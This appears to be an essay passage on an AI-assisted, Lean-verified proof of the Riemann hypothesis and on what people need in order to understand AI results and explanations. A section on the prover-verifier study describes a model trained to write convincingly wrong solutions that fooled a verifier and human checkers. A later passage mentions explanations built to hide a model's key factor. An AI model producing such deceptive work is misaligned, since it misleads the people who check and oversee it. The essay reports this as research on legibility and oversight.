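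*Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib announced "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November. They had run it through several independent checkers. This helps because programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). A separate check at the University of Waterloo found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems it depends on (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

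### What people understood, and when

Alpöge did understand part of the argument. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he built on the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

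He also said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said the number was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he had thought he couldn't produce anything readable, so he had made the text as long as possible. He agreed with critics that the Lean code was "full of garbage".

Much of the code turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a version of about 76,000 lines that he had produced with colleagues and Claude, along with a more readable one of about 300,000. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, Sernau and Claude expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it, and repackaged it. They also replaced some parts with new arguments.

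*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the proof into three steps:

1. A certain sum over the primes stays below a limit throughout some very long stretches of numbers. Each stretch runs from a number Y to Y to the power 1.5, for example from 10,000 to 1,000,000.
2. A zero with a real part above ½ would push the sum over that limit somewhere in those stretches, so there is no such zero.
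3. The zeros lie symmetrically on either side of ½. Since there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

The second and third steps use methods specialists already knew. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, still a draft, reduces that step to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the rest but also leaves the key estimate unproved. A mathematician who has read either can explain why a stray zero would contradict the limit, but not why the limit holds.

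The first summaries by various groups covered only the top 15 to 20 per cent of the proof, says Siniša Slijepčević in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. The team he leads in Zagreb went further, using several dozen AI agents to work through the central construction layer by layer. This took four days and hundreds of prompts from mathematicians to stop the agents getting lost. In early December Slijepčević said that people now understood the key elements well. A professional mathematician could read and check the whole proof, but it would probably take several years.

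At least two other written versions of the proof exist, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that AI did much of the work on them and that no independent person has reviewed them in full. So the claim that nobody understood the proof was true on 20 November but an exaggeration two weeks later.

### What mathematicians objected to

Some of the complaints were about Alpöge's conduct. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it, and Andrew Granville of Montreal thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. If Alpöge had waited a few months and done so, neither would have had much to object to.

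Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected to the proof itself, saying that mathematics, like the rest of science, is really about the question "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, was more hopeful and thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understood it. Their views overlap, since Maynard's praise also depends on an understanding that mathematicians didn't yet have.

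Before the announcement, an interviewer spent about a year and a half asking mathematicians how they would feel about such a proof. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarizes their answers. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin said that a vast Lean proof nobody could read would not be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for him. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, thought it would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could split it up and study one part at a time, which is roughly what they did.

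### A proof without AI

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proof, by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher there. Masullo had worked on it for twelve years without using AI, according to Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l'hypothèse de Riemann*. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reports that the manuscript is 940 pages long and that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. Datta adds that the proof had gaps in its logic and that Masullo released it only because of Alpöge's announcement. It had no Lean version, so mathematicians had to check it by reading.

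The two proofs have opposite weaknesses. Masullo can presumably say what each part of his argument is for, but nobody has shown that the argument works. If one of the gaps can't be filled, he will have the right answer for the wrong reason, as Newton did with the dice. To understand why the hypothesis is true, a person needs a correct argument that she can follow, and in November neither proof gave her one.

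### Does Claude understand the proof?

Finding a proof with Lean's help doesn't require understanding it. Lean reports which steps fail, so a system could try one step after another until the kernel accepted a proof.

There are signs that Claude did more than this. For a sum over the primes up to X, it suggested a chain of about √X transformations, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this idea would astonish other mathematicians, and trying short chains at random seems unlikely to produce it.

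The shortened proof is further evidence of understanding, because replacing part of a proof with a simpler argument requires someone to work out what that part contributes to the rest. Volunteers had used automatic tools to delete code that the final theorems never used, but ITHome reports that this removed at most 8 per cent and that the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau and Claude removed more than 99 per cent. Claude wrote the code, but Sernau and his colleagues gave it directions and Lean checked the results, so we can't tell how much Claude would have managed alone.

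A better test would ask what happens to the proof when its assumptions change. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function with much the same symmetry as the zeta function but with zeros off the line. The proof must fail for this function, because the proof's conclusion is false for it. An examiner could ask Claude which step fails and why, without letting it use Lean or the internet. A good answer would have to mention a property that the zeta function has and the other function lacks, such as a product formula over the primes. Textbooks discuss this example, so the examiner should invent others too.

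If Claude answered such questions well, a defender of an ability-based account should say it understands the proof. A defender of a model-based account would also want evidence from inside Claude, like that from the Othello network. On either account, the proof alone can't show that Claude understands it, since a lucky search could have produced the same 17 million lines.

### The four-colour theorem

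Mathematicians had a similar argument about a computer proof in the 1970s. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest one. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one. A computer checked that each arrangement could be replaced by a simpler one, leaving a smaller map that still needed five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs a fifth colour.

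In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) recall that mathematicians debated whether Appel and Haken had proved the four-color theorem or merely shown it to be true. They came to accept the proof partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand both it and the program. Anyone who learns the strategy can explain why it is enough to check a finite list of arrangements, but the only explanation for why every arrangement passes is that the computer checked each one.

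In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston thought that this dispute had little to do with doubts about the theorem. Mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He held that their work is valuable because it helps people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way of doing that.

Mathematicians also need proofs to find out when their intuitions are wrong. In interviews that HeadTopics summarizes, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers says he does mathematics to understand, and that he needs rigorous proofs because human intuition makes mistakes. A traditional proof usually served both purposes, since a mathematician had to follow it to check it. Lean can check a proof without anyone following the argument, so a proof can now show that a result is correct without helping anyone understand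 it.

It is hard to predict whether people will find a clearer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the length of the first proof is evidently a poor guide to how simple the best one will be. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, says in the same interviews that the four-colour theorem still has no conceptually clear proof. But in October 2026 OpenAI released a 49-page AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and a few weeks later Radziwiłł said he had reduced the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

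### Badly explained, or too long for a lifetime?

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, another of the mathematicians interviewed, said people might not understand a proof because it is badly explained or because it is too complex for anyone to read in a lifetime. Many mathematicians would try to work out a badly explained proof, and AI could help them. A proof too complex to read would make them more confident of something they already strongly believed, but it wouldn't change their working lives much.

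Suppose a mathematician spends ten minutes on each line of Lean and works 2,000 hours a year. She would finish 12,000 lines a year, so Alpöge's 17 million lines would take her about 1,400 years. Sernau's 76,000 lines would take a little over six years, which fits Slijepčević's estimate of several years.

By this reckoning, mathematicians went in five days from a proof that nobody could read in a lifetime to one that somebody could, although the theorem hadn't changed. Litt's distinction therefore applies to particular written proofs. A theorem would be beyond us only if every proof of it were too long or too hard. Logicians have shown that some short statements have only enormously long proofs, which is a problem for the claim that machines can always teach us what they understand. But showing that a theorem people care about is one of these statements is very difficult.

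Litt's second category is also relative to human beings. ITHome reports that a powerful computer could compile the original 17 million lines in about 21 hours. For a reader that could go through the lines at that speed and remember them, even Alpöge's version might just be badly explained.

### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni consider what science should do if AI systems become better than people at its core tasks. In their view one indispensable aim of science is human understanding that a whole community shares and passes on to new members. They distinguish three dimensions of it, and people had made different progress on each with the Riemann proof by early December:

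| Dimension | What people must be able to do | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Explain the claims, assumptions, methods and limitations | Specialists could explain the outline and some of the first step |
| Critical assessment | Challenge, evaluate and if necessary reject the claims | Anyone could rerun the checkers, but few could judge the ideas in the first step |
| Capability retention | Keep doing the work without depending on a particular AI system | Mathematicians had relied heavily on AI even to write the guides |

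The third dimension is the easiest to overlook because nothing goes wrong while the AI system is available. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned a new programming library. Those who had AI help did not save much time, and they later understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding errors.

A verified finding, in Heidari and Mohseni's terms, is one that somebody has checked by methods the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. An understood finding is a verified one that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. If AI systems produce findings faster than people can absorb them, a growing share will be verified but not understood. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing this gap:

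- **Labelling.** A paper that reports a result found by AI should state whether any human can explain why it holds.
- **Dependence.** An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands should say so.
- **Building understanding.** Funders should pay for the work of turning verified findings into understood ones, and institutions should give credit for it.
- **Priority.** This work should start with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect decisions about what research is for.

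Some people working on the Riemann proof in effect already follow the first rule. Sernau's release came with a statement that no mathematician had read all of it, and Holtz's abstract says which estimate is missing.

Ken Ono of the University of Virginia says in the interviews that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have normally stated this assumption, because the hypothesis might have been false. They can now drop that warning, but Heidari and Mohseni's second rule would require a new one, that their results depend on a theorem whose proof people don't yet understand.

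The new warning is less urgent than the old one. A paper that assumed the hypothesis could have turned out to be wrong, whereas one that relies on the Lean proof lacks only an explanation of why the hypothesis is true. The labels matter more in medicine. A clinical trial shows that a drug works in the kinds of people who took part, so a doctor whose patient is different needs some idea of how the drug works. A mathematical proof covers every case in the theorem, so mathematicians who don't understand it mainly lose help with the next theorem.

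The definition of an understood finding also does not specify how many people must understand it, or how well. Perhaps a dozen specialists could explain most of the Riemann proof by now. A yes-or-no label would hide this partial understanding, so it would be more useful to say which parts people can explain.

### We already rely on experts

Most mathematicians can't follow Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, but they use the theorem because specialists have checked the proof. Heidari and Mohseni discuss Ortmann's argument that people can rely on an AI system in the same way, as long as someone has established that it is reliable. The Riemann proof fits this argument well, because several independent kernels checked every step, which no human referee could do.

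Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people rely on an expert, someone in the community still understands, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If an AI system produces a result that no human understands, the community as a whole lacks understanding of it. They accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge but deny that it is enough for understanding.

Ortmann could agree with that. Mathematicians are entitled to use the Riemann hypothesis, but using it doesn't mean they understand why it is true. The remaining disagreement is about whether it matters if no human ever understands why.

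Anyone can ask Claude about the proof, so being able to question the source doesn't distinguish experts from AI systems either. Experts are accountable, whereas Claude has no reputation to lose and no professional body can discipline it. But an accountable person who can't explain the result doesn't supply the missing understanding. Tao noted that this proof at least had a human author to consult, but that author referred people to the Lean code for the parts Claude had worked out.

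A related objection is that scientists lose understanding all the time. Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni answer that in the past the understanding usually passed to somebody else, such as the people who wrote the software. But AI can take over a task without any human having the understanding that used to go with it.

### Anaesthesia and the cost of delay

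Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. If patients had had to wait for an explanation, many would have suffered or died. If an AI system found a cure that nobody understood, doctors might also have to choose between using it and waiting for an explanation.

Under Heidari and Mohseni's rules, doctors could use a treatment as soon as trials showed that it worked, labeled as not yet understood, while researchers looked for the explanation. Heidari and Mohseni accept that researchers who are explaining one cure aren't looking for the next. They think the explanation is worth that time because a society that doesn't understand what it relies on can't foresee failures or correct them.

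Some research may be too urgent to wait for people to understand it. Suppose a new virus is spreading and an AI system could design a vaccine in a week if nobody stopped to interpret its intermediate results. Heidari and Mohseni would allow researchers to skip that interpretation on four conditions: the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide democratically to set understanding aside, the researchers disclose that they did so, and the results get priority for later explanation. People must also keep control of what the research is for.

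The democratic condition could defeat the purpose, since a vote might take longer than developing the vaccine. Governments could avoid this by deciding in advance what counts as an emergency and who may declare one.

### Could AI systems be members of the scientific community?

If Claude understands the proof, and we count Claude as a member of the mathematical community, then the community already understands it. The only thing missing would be a human who understands it.

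Heidari and Mohseni reply that the aim they defend is human understanding, so Claude's wouldn't count towards it even if Claude were a member. They give three reasons for caring about human understanding in particular, so their reply doesn't rest only on a definition. Human understanding is valuable in itself, it lets people detect and correct failures, and a society can't govern itself without understanding what it is doing. They concede that the second reason would be weaker if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and shared human aims.

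These reasons don't apply equally to the Riemann proof. People have already ruled out errors about as thoroughly as they can, and a society doesn't need to understand the zeros of the zeta function to govern itself. The remaining reason is that understanding is good in itself, but it might be just as good for Claude to understand why the hypothesis is true as for a person to.

But Radziwiłł and his colleagues wanted to know the answer to "why?" themselves, not just for an answer to exist. This gives mathematicians a good reason to keep working on the proof, whether or not Claude understands it. It is a weaker reason for the public to pay them, unless other people also want to know the answer or value something else the work leads to.

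## What do people need from an AI system's explanation?

Mathematicians who can't follow a checked proof at least know that every step in it is correct. A doctor who uses an AI model usually has only a prediction and a record of how often earlier predictions were right. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that, to understand the disease better, the doctor more often needs evidence that the model's predictions reflect the causes of the disease than an explanation of how the model works.

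### Deep Patient and the missing evidence

*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) begins with a model that is easy to follow. Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If fewer than 30 per cent of a coin's neighbours were of its own kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square. He repeated this until no coin needed to move, and by then the board was segregated.

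The model showed that segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without racist institutions, but not that any real city had become segregated this way. To show that, researchers needed evidence that people have such preferences and act on them, and they gathered some only years later. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", which tracing the path of every coin would not have reduced.

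Sullivan's main case is Deep Patient, a neural network that uses medical records to predict which diseases people will develop. It predicted severe diabetes, schizophrenia and many other conditions more accurately than competing models. But it had trouble with diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its designers suspected this was because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests a patient has had does little to predict the disease. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, not only the disease.

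Suppose doctors order a certain test for 100 of their 1,000 patients because something about them looks worrying. Of those 100, 40 develop the disease, compared with 18 of the other 900. A model that looks only at whether a doctor ordered the test will correctly give the first group a risk of 40 per cent and the second a risk of 2 per cent. But if the hospital starts testing everybody, the model will give all 1,000 patients a risk of 40 per cent, when only 58, or about 6 per cent, will develop the disease. The model gets this what-if question wrong because ordering a test doesn't cause the disease.

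Sullivan compares Deep Patient with two other networks that are just as opaque. One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a good guide to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding, at least for the mostly white skin it trained on. The other network was given five photographs of a gay person and five of a straight person, and identified which was which with 91 per cent accuracy for men and 83 per cent for women. Its designers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation and facial features. But the photographs came from dating sites, and the network also picked up on grooming and poses. Since the networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that how much each one helps people understand depends on the evidence linking it to the world.

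Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that Sullivan's comparison with Schelling's model is misleading, because Schelling invented his rule, whereas a machine learning model is grounded in data. According to Jensen, people lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind the regularities the model has found. On this view, Deep Patient is more like Kepler's ellipses, which described the orbits without explaining them. Sullivan and Jensen could recommend many of the same clinical studies, but Jensen would not say that a model explains a disease until somebody had found the mechanism.

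Neither of them treats ignorance of how the network works as the main obstacle. But looking inside a model is one way to find out whether its link to the world is sound. Anyone who saw that a model relied on the ordering of tests would know it might fail if the hospital changed its policy. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model of deaths from pneumonia that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home. The researchers noticed the problem because the model consisted of rules they could read. A neural network trained on the same records might have learned the same thing without anybody noticing.

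Sullivan's later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that the more harm a mistaken conclusion could do, the better the outside evidence for a model should be and the more transparent the model should be. This seems right. A doctor trying to understand a disease doesn't need to understand the model for its own sake, but someone may have to look inside it to check whether its results are about the disease.

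Astronomers have dealt with a similar problem with computer simulations. Two decades ago, some dismissed colleagues who relied on simulations as not doing real theory, as Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) recall in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*. Astronomers now accept simulations but still check them against observations. Ting and colleagues think opaque AI models may become useful in the same way if astronomers develop standards for checking them.

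### Why a list of weights explains nothing

Suppose Deep Patient's designers gave a doctor the whole network, including its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. The weights and the network's structure determine what the model will predict for any record, so together they describe the model completely. A computer can use them to work out what the model would have predicted if the patient had been ten years younger. The doctor can't, so they give her no understanding of the model, let alone of the disease. Stuart makes a similar point about detail in general, that a person doesn't understand history just by standing in an archive.

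A much shorter description might not help either. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, imagine a system that uses traffic cameras to predict congestion at a road junction. It follows a simple rule that more activity in a certain set of pixels makes a jam more likely. If those pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule means nothing to a traffic engineer. If they show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction, she can see why the rule works and can ask whether it will still work when roadworks divert the traffic. If they show a car park in another part of the city, she knows what the pixels show but not why activity there predicts jams at the junction.

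Nyrup and Robinson list five obstacles to explaining an AI system. Its owners may keep it secret, which is the only obstacle that publishing the weights removes. The audience may not know the technical terms, and the system may be too complex to reason about. Its quantities may not match any concept the audience has, or the audience may know too little about the subject to see why those quantities matter.

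### An explanation for whom, and for what?

Páez was among the first to argue that the study of explainable AI should start from what it takes for people to understand. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) observes that researchers often build explanations for themselves rather than for the people who will use them. A parole officer who relies on an AI model is not going to become a computer scientist, so she may need something more like a subway map, which distorts the distances between stations but has to show the right stations and connections. The designer of such an explanation has to balance accuracy against ease of understanding, and tell her where the explanation stops being reliable.

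Páez doubts that users can understand a model just by changing its inputs and watching the results. A doctor who raises a patient's age in the record and sees the predicted risk go up has learned only the effect of that one change. Páez thinks that genuine what-if reasoning requires some knowledge of how the whole model works. This requirement may be too strict, because a person who tries enough well-chosen changes can form a good theory of the model, much as scientists do with nature. But she will need to test her theory on cases she hasn't tried.

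Nyrup and Robinson turn this approach into a definition, which they call explanatory pragmatism. A system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience information that lets it draw the inferences it needs for its purpose. In their example, Mo may say he understands his fridge because he knows how to keep food fresh in it. When it breaks down, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill, who can repair it, were there. He knows as much about the fridge as before, but his purpose has changed. Similarly, nobody can say whether an AI system is explainable without specifying to whom and for what purpose.

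This view adds purposes to the thesis of subject-relativity, and it faces a similar objection. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) holds that a correct explanation may not be a good one for its audience, but raises the question of how to keep such a view from becoming subjective. Nyrup and Robinson consider a patient in a coma. An AI system predicts that he won't recover, and his relatives ask why. The relatives believe in astrology, and the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about his illness. By Nyrup and Robinson's definition, an account of the positions of the stars could then be a good explanation.

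They accept this result but add that people almost always want the story to be true as well. They think giving the relatives only a comforting story is an ethical mistake, and that it is better to argue about that openly than to hide it in a definition of "explanation". That is a reasonable way to settle what hospitals should do. But if the purpose is to understand a phenomenon, the explanation already has to be true. Astrology would not help the relatives understand the illness, because it would give them wrong answers about what might have changed its course.

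### One prediction and four people who need it explained

Nyrup and Robinson apply their definition to a model that a team in China built to predict whether patients with brain injuries would regain consciousness within twelve months. The model uses nine inputs, some from brain scans and the rest being the patient's age, the cause of the injury and how long the patient has been unconscious. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score on a 23-point scale. Its predictions were right for 88 per cent of the patients it had not trained on, including some from another hospital.

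A model with nine weights is about as easy to describe as a medical model can be. Nyrup and Robinson consider what researchers and doctors would need to know about it, and we can extend their approach to other people, such as the patient's relatives, who have to ask on the patient's behalf because the patient is unconscious.

| Who | What they must decide | What they need to find out | What would help |
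|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | Whether to continue life support | How often does the model miss someone who will wake? | Error rates in plain words, and what waiting or further tests could reveal |
| Doctor | How much weight to give the prediction | Does a favourable blood test add anything to it? | Knowledge of what the scans measure and how it relates to other tests |
| Auditor | Whether a new hospital may use the model | Will it work for patients unlike those it trained on? | Results for each group of patients, and research on what affects the scans |
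| Developer | How to improve the model | Which inputs led to the wrong predictions? | The weights, the training data and a list of errors |

Relatives could make little use of the nine weights. It would help them more to know how the model did on eight patients in the test data who regained consciousness although doctors had given them scores below 7, the level at which the law allowed families to withdraw life support. The model correctly predicted that seven of them would recover. Relatives should know that the model can identify patients whom doctors would have missed, that it missed one of these eight, and that eight patients are too few for a reliable error rate.

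The doctor has to combine the prediction with other evidence. Suppose she thinks a patient has an even chance of recovery. A favourable prediction is four times as likely for patients who will recover as for those who won't, and a positive blood test for some enzyme is three times as likely. If the two are independent, together they raise the odds of recovery to 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. But if the enzyme comes from the same brain activity that the scan measures, the blood test may add nothing, leaving the odds at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. She can't learn from the model's weights which figure is right, because that depends on where the enzyme comes from, which perhaps nobody knows yet.

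An auditor advising another hospital worries instead that the model may be less accurate for some groups of patients. The model relies heavily on activity in a group of brain areas called the default mode network. Depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty can all affect this activity, and neuroscientists don't know whether they still do after a severe brain injury. Suppose the new hospital has 1,000 patients with such injuries, of whom 100 take antidepressants. If the model is right about 810 of the 900 who don't take them but only 60 of the 100 who do, its overall accuracy is 87 per cent, almost the same as before. The auditor would find the problem only by checking the model's accuracy for each group separately.

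Only the developer can make direct use of the weights. If the model keeps making mistakes about older patients, she can check how heavily it weighs age and whether it was trained on data from enough of them. But she still needs to know something about brains to judge whether a change would improve the model or only make it fit the existing data more closely.

Sometimes people need less explanation than researchers expect. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital system, built by Mark Sendak and colleagues, that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors wanted to know what data the system used, how its builders had tested it and which decisions it was meant to support. They were not interested in what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. Two specially trained nurses watched the system's output and helped the doctors act on it.

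According to *Explainable AI in healthcare*, patients, doctors and others want causal explanations, but the methods researchers use to explain AI models often can't supply them. These methods can describe what affects a model's prediction, which may not be what affects the patient.

### When does a simple explanation mislead?

The model with nine inputs is simple enough to explain directly. For a neural network, researchers often build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. One well-known method, LIME, makes small changes to one patient's record, measures how the network's prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results.

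Suppose a network gives each patient a risk score equal to the square of the difference between their temperature and 37 degrees. A patient at 39 degrees scores 4. LIME tries nearby temperatures, finds scores of 1 at 38 degrees and 9 at 40, and fits a straight line on which each extra degree adds 4 points. The line is a helpful summary for this patient. But a doctor who follows it down to 35 degrees gets a score below zero, while the network gives 4, because being too cold is as dangerous as being too hot.

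Critics object that such explanations are rationalizations. The simple model doesn't do the same calculation as the network and sometimes gives a different answer. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reports tests in which the best such method agreed with the original model only about 85 per cent of the time. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that these explanations "must be wrong" and that people should stop using opaque models for important decisions.

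The philosopher Will Fleisher defended the simple models in 2022 by comparing them to idealizations in science. The ideal gas law contains falsehoods too, yet people learn how gases behave from it. As Sullivan summarizes his case, methods like LIME simplify, highlight the factors that made a difference, and focus on one causal pattern in the original model. If the law can still provide understanding, a LIME explanation's falsehood alone doesn't show that the explanation can't.

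Sullivan agrees that a simplification isn't bad just because it is false, but thinks each one must be justified. She contrasts the ideal gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model's designers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, the model overestimated the farms' share of the pollution, and the designers later dropped the assumption. Sullivan adopts Strevens's standard that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference. The Dutch model failed this standard because it distorted how much each source contributed, which is what people were using it to find out. Sullivan applies the same standard to the leading methods for explaining AI models and finds that they often fail it. In one study she cites, researchers managed to produce LIME explanations that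 hid the most important factor in a model's decisions.

Fleisher's defence therefore shows that simple explanations can provide understanding, but not that any particular one does. Whether an explanation provides understanding also depends on who uses it. The straight line is good enough for a nurse who wants to know whether one more degree would matter for the patient in front of her, but it would be dangerous for someone writing a rule for the whole ward.

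### Do simpler models and clearer solutions help?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which 3,800 people predicted the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants had a model that used two facts about each apartment, and others had one that used eight. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers kept the models' predictions nearly the same, so only the presentation differed.

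People who could see the weights of the two-fact model were the best at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely when doing so would have helped. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as a prediction that was far too high for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers thought the extra information had overloaded them. Someone following the arithmetic may forget to check whether the apartment is unusual.

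In the 2024 OpenAI study *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained language models to write solutions to school mathematics problems. When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, the solutions became harder for people to check. They then trained a large model together with a much smaller one that tried to judge whether each solution was right. They rewarded the large model sometimes for correct solutions that the small one accepted, and sometimes for wrong solutions that it accepted. The small model gradually got better at rejecting wrong solutions.

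As training went on, people with limited time also got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones, which had become more convincing too. The model trained to write clearer solutions gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained for correctness alone. The method makes honest work easier to check but doesn't reliably protect people from dishonest work. It also measures whether people can tell that a solution is correct, which they might be able to do without being able to solve a similar problem themselves.

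Both studies used tasks that are very easy for today's models, and newer research more often examines what people have learned. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) cites several examples, including a 2025 study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than those who worked without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers did far better on the practice problems than those who never had a chatbot, and about as well in the exam.

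In a study of physics students at Harvard, also from 2025, Greg Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class in which students worked actively on problems. Students who used the tutor learned more than twice as much in less time. The researchers had designed the tutor to take students through the material one step at a time and had given it correct solutions to work from. The contrast with the Turkish chatbot suggests that the benefit depends on whether the system leaves students some of the thinking to do.

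That is harder to arrange at work, where people usually want the answer. Zhu and colleagues report that when Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2026) tuned an AI system to improve both people's decisions and their learning, the gains in learning were less consistent. It also matters whether people use explanations alone or in groups. In *Better Together* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2026), people new to AI found it easier to concentrate when they worked alone, but had nobody to discuss the explanations with. Groups could pool what they understood, but relied heavily on social dynamics. A confident member may then persuade the others of a wrong interpretation.

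Results like these have moved some researchers away from treating an explanation as a text to be handed over. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) describes explaining as an interaction whose success depends partly on people's goals and tools. A doctor is more likely to understand if she can ask "What if the patient's kidneys were healthy?" and try to predict the answer before seeing it than if she reads a paragraph.

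### The feeling without the understanding

An explanation can make people feel they understand even if it teaches them nothing. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn of three such illusions in science. Scientists may believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because an AI system gives them good predictions. They may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. And they may believe an AI system has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

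The first illusion resembles what Rozenblit and Keil found with zips and can openers. People easily mistake having access to an explanation for being able to give one. A language model may make this worse, because its answers are fluent and always available. The doctor follows each sentence easily and takes that ease as a sign that she has understood the disease.

Pictures can have the same effect. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of trained networks, destroying what the networks had learned, and then made new maps. With some widely used methods, the maps hardly changed. Those maps showed features of the image, such as the outlines of objects, and very little about the network. A radiologist who found such a map convincing would have been just as convinced by one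 from a network whose weights had been scrambled.

Zhu and colleagues warn that neither confidence nor finding an explanation clear is enough to show that someone has understood. They also distinguish doing well straight away from lasting learning. A test should therefore compare how well people think they understand with what they can do afterwards without help.

Suppose 90 doctors study an AI model's predictions about a disease. Thirty get a correct explanation, thirty get an equally fluent one with the causes mixed up, and thirty get only the predictions. A week later all of them rate their understanding out of seven and answer what-if questions about new patients, without the AI system. The results might look like this:

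| Explanation | Average rating out of 7 | New questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 50% |
| Correct | 5.5 | 70% |
| Causes mixed up | 5.5 | 45% |

In this invented example, both explanations produce the same feeling, but only the correct one produces understanding. If the researchers had tested only the correct explanation, they might have concluded that the doctors' ratings were a good measure. They needed the new questions to tell the two explanations apart.

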